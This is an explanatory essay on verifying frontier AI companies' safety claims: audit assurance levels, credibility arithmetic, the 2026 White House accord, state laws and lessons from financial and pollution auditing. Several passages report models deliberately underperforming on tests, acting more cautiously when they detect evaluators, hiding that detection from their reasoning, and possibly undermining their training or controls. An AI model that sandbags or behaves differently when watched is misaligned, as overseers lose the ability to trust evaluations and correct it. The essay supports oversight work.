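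Legal penalties work much better on precise claims. If a company reports 4 failures in 1,000 tests and a prosecutor finds 24 in its logs, the prosecutor can prove the claim false, but no log could prove that the testing wasn't "thorough". An honest company can therefore gain credibility by making a precise claim, because a dishonest company would risk more by making the same claim. But that legal risk also gives every company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague claims. A law against false statements could make safety claims less informative, unless it also requires companies to make specific ones.

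SB 53 exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. In the earlier formula, the law can increase *h*, the chance that a company admits a danger it has found. It does little to increase *d*, the chance that the company's tests find the danger in the first place; increasing *d* requires someone to examine the tests.

### The case for frontier AI auditing

Brundage left OpenAI and now works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. He and dozens of co-authors published *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. Some of the co-authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which already test models for developers and would probably get more work if companies adopted the paper's proposal.

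The paper proposes that outside experts verify developers' safety and security claims and judge the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. These experts would need deep but secure access to information that the public doesn't have.

Brundage and colleagues give several reasons why publishing more information wouldn't be enough. Some details have to stay secret because they would help criminals or competitors, and many others mean little to non-experts. Published results rarely include the exact test conditions or show whether the company softened or withheld bad news. Companies keep some dangerous models for internal use only. A capable model might also deliberately perform badly on a test, which outsiders would struggle to detect from its final answers alone.

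Auditors must at least be able to send a model large numbers of questions. For more demanding audits, they may need its weights, the ability to retrain it, and a version without safeguards, which shows what could happen if the safeguards failed. They also need incident reports, decision logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and interviews with staff. To prevent leaks, they could work at the company's offices or on monitored devices. The company shouldn't be able to watch their tests, because it could then train its models to pass. If it refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should take that into account in their conclusions, as financial auditors do.

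Auditors disagree about which kind of access matters most. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people. He told Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) developed a review method built around interviews. They wrote questions for each group involved with a system, from managers to the people it affects, and a rubric for scoring both how an organization built the system and how well it works. They tested the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. Neither tool resembles a frontier model, so this is only modest support for the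 idea.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. An audit of Larch 2.1 could be accurate even if the company were running a more dangerous version internally. The findings could also go out of date if the company later connected Larch to a new tool. Larch might refuse a harmful request but help when the same request is split into several harmless-looking steps. And good safeguards on the public product would be of little use if thieves could copy the weights from a poorly protected server.

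### The four AI Assurance Levels

Since not every audit can examine everything, the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors take more on trust, so they can detect mistakes and carelessness but probably not deliberate fraud.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors assume about the company | What they could still miss | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
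|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; questions to several model versions and some internal information | Its statements are largely true | Gaps between policy and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; deeper access to key systems, internal documents and staff | It isn't actively deceiving them, and the areas they sample are typical | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
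| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | It may hide things, but their monitoring of it works | Tampered monitoring or chips; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | It will cheat whenever it can | Completely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

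An AAL-1 auditor of Larch would run her own hacking tests and take the company's word that it will release the version she tested. At AAL-2, she would repeat some of the company's tests, check statistically that the public model is the one she examined, and ask staff whether they followed the 1% rule. At AAL-3, she would see every version of Larch, including those that customers never get, and would review the release decision while the company was making it. At AAL-4, she would rely on attestation by the hardware and destroy some chips to look for tampering.

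Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year, though these costs are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think that AAL-4, which borrows from arms treaty verification, might one day be needed to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

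### How much an audit should change a listener's mind

Suppose an auditor passes 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. In the formula for updating a belief, *a* is now 0.9 and *b* is 0.1. If the listener starts out 70% confident that the system is safe, a pass gives:

0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.63 / 0.66 ≈ 0.95

A fail from this auditor would lower their confidence to about 21%. A pass would satisfy even the earlier listener who needed to be more than 90% confident before accepting a system. In the earlier examples, the company's own assurance raised confidence only to 71% or, at best, 88%.

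But *b* can be as low as 0.1 only if the company can't easily fool the auditor. Suppose a light audit and a deep one both pass 10% of unsafe systems when the company is honest, but when it tries to deceive the auditor, the light audit passes 90% and the deep one passes 20%. The value of a pass then depends on how likely the listener thinks the company is to try to deceive an auditor if its system is unsafe.

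| Chance of attempted deception, in the listener's view | Confidence after passing the light audit | Confidence after passing the deep audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% |
| 20% | 89% | 95% |
| 60% | 78% | 93% |

The most distrustful listener here gains 15 percentage points from the deeper audit, while one who trusts the company completely gains nothing. The 74% of Americans with little or no trust in AI companies' leaders therefore have the most to gain from the higher assurance levels, if they believe the auditors. An AAL-1 audit relies largely on the company's honesty, which many of these Americans doubt.

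### How close companies are to the higher levels

Outside evaluators gained much deeper access during 2026. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier evaluations. On September 29, the leaders of six companies signed an accord at the White House. Each company promised to work with an independent external auditor, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

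Anthropic has since gone further than the accord requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI agreed to let six people from Apollo Research work inside the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that these evaluators will have limited access and will look for signs that models try to undermine their own training or the controls placed on them. OpenAI's chief executive had promised employee-level access in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements OpenAI signed but argues that they don't meet that promise.

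Both arrangements involve much more than sending questions to a finished model, but neither appears to reach AAL-3. AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors who stay for years, can examine anything, and are paid by someone other than the company. A four-month visit with restricted access is closer to AAL-2. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) pointed out in September that safety claims still depended entirely on evaluations that companies produced themselves or bought from assessors they chose.

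No company seems to have announced an AAL-3 audit, let alone an AAL-4 one, and early 2027 now looks optimistic for the first AAL-3 audit. The six companies that signed the accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. But the commitment is voluntary, and Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Illinois has gone further with a law requiring annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

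### When a checkable claim misses the point

A claim can be precise, true and fully verified but tell people little about what worries them. The Larch test covers only hacking. Suppose a listener sees a 30% chance that the model is unsafe, with 10 points of that from hacking and 20 from everything else. If the auditor who passes 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones checks only for hacking, a pass raises the listener's confidence that Larch is safe overall from 70% to 77%. A pass would raise it to 95% if the audit covered every risk with the same accuracy.

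Companies also have a reason to make claims about whatever is easiest to prove. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors can make a similar mistake, often unintentionally, by examining what is easiest to see instead of what is most dangerous. One defense is to let evaluators choose what to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead starts from developers' own safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or refute. This makes the findings clear, but they are only as useful as the claims tested. An audit probably needs to test the developer's claims and also let evaluators choose what to check.

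The test may also fail to measure what its designers intended. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes reliable evaluations as notoriously difficult to construct, and adds that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system. For example, Larch's testers might write clever requests in English but never try the languages in which its safeguards are weakest.

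Models can also behave differently when someone is testing them. In an interview about AI auditing, Lawfare and Brundage discussed this kind of difficulty as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software recognized emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to cheat, but a model might learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it.

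Krywko reports an August 2026 study in which the research group Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones no longer did, which makes this change in behavior harder to detect.

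Chiodo's solution is to sample a model's behavior when it has no sign of being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples won't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, and Larch's company could use each method to check the other. The company could state that its claim lapses if Larch gives harmful help noticeably more often in real use than in the test.

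Testing the finished model also comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final version could have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A claim that Larch is safe to release does not cover whether it was safe to train, or to use inside the company for months beforehand. The company would need to make separate claims about those stages and give outsiders access early enough to check them.

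Finally, auditors can't publish everything they learn. A full account of Larch's four failures would show criminals how to get past its safeguards. Dario Amodei has said Anthropic would keep the right to remove sensitive security, legal and proprietary information from evaluators' reports, but not findings just because they were unfavorable. Chiodo thinks any such right defeats the purpose. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, expects decisions about what to remove to be political and commercial, not technical.

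Evaluators can reduce this problem by telling readers the limits of their work. In its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions it worked under and what it couldn't do. An auditor with the same right could report, for example, that she had seen all 1,000 of Larch's transcripts but none of its training data. Readers would then know not to treat her report as evidence about the training data.

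## What outside checking has delivered so far

Outside evaluators have published findings about frontier models since 2023. In November 2026, the Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, in which Stephen Casper and three co-authors examined 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations. The reports were published between March 2023 and August 2026. Casper and his co-authors looked for public evidence that companies or governments had responded to the reports' 1,120 distinct findings.

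### How companies responded

To identify findings that might call for a response, the researchers kept only adverse, empirical findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard under the frontier developers' own public safety frameworks. Of the 211 findings that remained, 179 met criteria the researchers had set in advance for significant risk.

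Judging findings by the companies' own frameworks was sensible, because the companies can't object that the standard isn't theirs. But it also means the count could miss a danger that no framework mentions.

The researchers found no adequate public response to 154 of the 179 significant findings (86.0%). They counted a response as adequate only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. It also had to be proportionate to the problem, and the company had to document it publicly and explicitly credit the finding.

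The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some documented influence on policy, but governments took binding action in only one of those cases.

The 86% figure doesn't show that companies ignored 86% of the problems. A company might fix a flaw in its next round of training without mentioning who found it. It might keep quiet about a new safeguard so that attackers don't learn how it works, or it might have found the same flaw itself months earlier. Companies had also had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026. The Belfer Center study therefore concludes that there is limited *public* evidence of companies responding consistently.

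But the lack of public evidence is a problem for credibility. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful company fixes 90% of the problems outsiders report, a careless one fixes 20%, and each publicly credits outsiders for only 15% of those fixes. A listener thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. An evaluator then reports a problem, and the company publishes nothing. The listener's estimate of the chance that the company is careful should fall only from 50% to 47%, because even careful companies usually publish nothing. If companies published every fix, the same silence would lower it to 11%.

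So when silence about fixes is normal, careless companies benefit and careful ones get no credit for most of their work. A careful company could earn more credit by publishing more of its fixes. In the example, one documented fix raises the listener's confidence from 50% to 82%. The need to keep security flaws secret is a weak reason not to publish, since software makers routinely fix a flaw first and then publish a notice crediting the person who found it.

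The missing responses also make it harder to interpret a company's statement that outside experts tested its model. The experts may have found a serious problem that the company fixed, or one that it left unfixed. Brundage and colleagues add that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risks, so even a documented fix may go unchecked.

Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, thinks outside testers can't change companies' behavior by themselves. She told Rubio-Licht (*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026) that testing also needs measurement standards, ways to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, mandatory fixes and a clear division of responsibilities, and that without these it could become "a checkbox exercise".

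American aviation shows that even a modest rule can help. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but it can't require them. However, the Department of Transportation must say within 90 days whether it will follow a recommendation addressed to it, and the board publicly tracks what happens next. An equivalent rule for AI would let outsiders know whether a company planned to fix a problem, though it wouldn't force the company to do so.

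### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control in the two-page document:

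- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

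The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by January 31, 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

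Anyone can check on January 1 whether a company has kept its promise to announce an auditor. The promise about board meetings is much weaker, because a company that aims to hold a meeting but doesn't has still kept its word. Hiring an auditor is only the first step, and the audit itself still has no deadline.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way to enforce it. None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. The accord might therefore make companies safer without making their claims more believable, because people who distrust a company would still depend on its board to act on the auditor's report.

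### State laws and the European code

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. In the report, they must summarize their assessment of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

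Singer and colleagues read the law as a response to a dilemma. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but they may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The "trust but verify" approach lets the state collect evidence for later laws, but so far the law supports trust much more than verification. It doesn't require an independent audit, and Singer and colleagues also say that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

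The law seems to have affected what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, reports in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions.

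New York and Illinois have followed California's law, with some changes. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Illinois goes furthest on outside checking. Its law requires annual audits and sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition.

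The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is a recognized way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Companies that sign the code give detailed reports about their most capable models to the European Commission's AI Office. The public may see only summaries. The code also calls for independent external evaluators in many cases, but it makes exceptions, for example when a company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

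How much these evaluators can learn depends on their access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. They also report that external evaluators often get limited access, information and time. Under the code's wording, a company could call a week with the finished model appropriate, even if another company offered months and a version without safeguards.

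| Rule | What the company must disclose | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Its plan for introducing technical controls | An auditor it hires, reporting to its board |
| California (SB 53) | Its framework and a report on each new model, to the public; serious incidents, to the state | State officials |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Its framework, to the public; incidents within 72 hours, to the state | A new state office |
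| Illinois (SB 315) | Its framework, reports on new models and audit results | An independent auditor, every year |
| EU code of practice | Its framework and model reports, to the AI Office; sometimes summaries, to the public | The AI Office, and often external evaluators |

Penalties for a false statement vary widely. The accord has none of its own. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that gives the Commission misleading information can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. In Illinois, the yearly audit matters more than the size of any fine, because a penalty deters lying only if someone is likely to discover the lie.

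Companies also face lawsuits under older laws. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A court can force a company to hand over internal documents, which no voluntary auditor can do. But a lawsuit usually begins after the harm has happened, so it is a poor substitute for checking a claim before people rely on it.

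### When the audited company pays

The accord and the Illinois law both rely on auditors, and a company would normally choose and pay its own, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a client, and the client is likely to come back for five more years if it passes. Failing the client puts $5 million at risk. If passing an unsafe system would cost the auditor $100 million in lost reputation, but there is only a 2% chance that anyone will find out, the expected cost of leniency is $2 million. The auditor would make more money by passing the system. A fee that doesn't depend on the verdict wouldn't change that, because the client can still hire someone else next year.

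Outside checks of frontier AI are scarce. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced who carried out and funded 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards. Developers had carried out 68% themselves. The same few outside organizations appeared in several developers' cards, and in some cases a developer had helped fund the organization evaluating its models. Much of the other money came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

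*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the kind of access they had, so readers often can't allow for those conflicts.

The best evidence on whether payment affects honesty comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many factories there had to commission a yearly audit from a private firm, which the factory chose and paid. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported a two-year randomized trial with 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers made several changes at once:

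- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover proper measurements.
- They sent other technicians to repeat some of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

The old system was close to useless. Its auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. So 93% of factories passed, although only 41% were within the limit. Even if every factory within the limit passed, a pass should have raised an observer's confidence that a factory was within the limit only from 41% to 44%.

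Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limits. If that reduction applied equally to the particulate readings, a factory that passed would have had about an 80% chance of being within the limit. Many auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using better auditors. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment.

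Because the trial introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, it can't show which mattered most. The repeat measurements may also be hard to copy in AI testing. A technician can put a probe in the same chimney and see whether the auditor lied, but two competent teams could test an AI model for dangerous abilities and honestly disagree.

Still, parts of the scheme would transfer to AI. Frontier developers could pay into a common fund, a regulator could assign auditors from an approved list, and another team could rerun a random sample of each auditor's tests. The main practical obstacle is the small number of qualified evaluators. If only three firms could do the work, random assignment would give each developer a one in three chance of getting the firm it would have chosen.

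### What finance learned from Enron

The Transparency Coalition argues that reputation keeps financial auditors honest, citing the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after it approved the false accounts of the energy company Enron. But the case also shows the limits of reputation, since Andersen had a great deal to lose and approved the accounts anyway. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, so Andersen could have lost its consulting work as well if it had audited Enron strictly.

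Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The following year, a jury convicted its auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice after Andersen staff had destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save Andersen.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and banned those auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Companies still pay their own auditors, but the act requires independent directors to hire them instead of managers. It also makes executives personally certify the accounts, with criminal penalties for knowingly certifying false ones.

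The inspections have shown why somebody needs to check the checkers. In 2023, the board's inspectors found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinion in about 46% of the audits they examined. (The inspectors look for riskier audits, so the typical rate is probably lower.)

The White House accord adopts one of these reforms, the independent committee of directors, but has no equivalent of the inspection board or the ban on consulting. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the objection is sound, because under the accord as written a firm could help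 design a company's safety controls and then certify that they work.

Some states have begun to work on rules for AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition reports that California passed one law to develop standards for auditors and another that creates a public registry and bans unregistered firms from offering AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors.

### Other threats to independence

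In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories call for AI companies to embed outside evaluators. The signatories say these evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose possible conflicts of interest. They also say AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluators, give them other significant business, or offer them payment that depends on their findings.

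These conditions would have ruled out the consulting that tied Andersen to Enron, but not the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, in which the client pays the auditor and can choose a different one next time. The letter also asks companies to bring in several organizations and let them explain where they disagree. That would help, because a company would find it harder to replace all its critics unnoticed.

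Working inside a company also gives auditors a social conflict of interest. Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk start going to Friday staff drinks, and then find it difficult to criticize people who have almost become their friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Bank regulators, who have placed examiners inside large banks for decades, face the same problem. They sometimes rotate staff to reduce it, though each new examiner then has to learn how the bank works.

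The company usually sets the terms of access as well. In October, Aswad questioned in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation would create meaningful oversight.

Other critics suspect evaluators of being too hard on AI. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about catastrophe from AI. If such ties make an evaluator too quick to see danger, its failing verdicts deserve less weight, but its passing verdicts deserve more. Suppose it passes only 60% of safe systems and 5% of unsafe ones. A listener who starts 70% confident that a system is safe should be 97% confident after a pass and still 50% after a fail. With the less biased auditor in an earlier example,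 those figures would be 95% and 21%.

People also move between companies and the groups that scrutinize them. *Trust but Verify* notes that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. That doesn't show that either was biased, and companies could benefit from hiring people who understand regulation. But an evaluator who hopes to work for a company has a reason not to offend it, and rules about fees wouldn't change that.

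### Can auditors keep up?

Some experts doubt that even an honest auditor could properly audit an AI system yet. Krywko reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves, and that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Anthropic published system cards for new models in July and September 2026, so a yearly audit of one model could be out of date within months. Few organizations could assemble the kind of audit team that Chiodo considers necessary. Chiodo argues that the team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because only someone in the same role can properly check each developer's work.

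Evaluators reply that they have often fallen behind because companies gave them too little access or gave it too late. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that evaluators have mostly worked outside the company and tested models shortly before release, which reveals little about risks from the company's own systems and practices. According to the paper, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026. In October, METR reported that outside researchers with deep access had found gaps in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents.

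Professional auditors also say they have existing standards to build on. Desai points out that assurance firms have spent decades developing standards for competence and independence in finance, cybersecurity and privacy. She wants them to work with technical evaluators, who understand how models behave but may know less about judging a company's internal controls. One new service combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every three months.

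This is a good reply when the question is whether a company does what it says. A company's rules for approving a release change more slowly than its models. An auditor can compare those rules with the company's records and interview the people involved. She doesn't need to solve an open research problem to find that a manager approved a model before the required tests had finished.

More access and more frequent testing are a much weaker answer when the question is what a model will do. An auditor with more access still has to work out how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognizes its tester. Steinhardt of Transluce told Krywko that "we don't really know how to solve it as a field". Testing every three months instead of every year would only repeat the same uncertain measurement more often.

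An auditor could be very confident that a company followed its safety procedures and much less confident that the resulting model is safe. Her report should give the two opinions separately. Otherwise, readers could easily make the same mistake as shoppers who took the WebTrust seal as a sign of better products.
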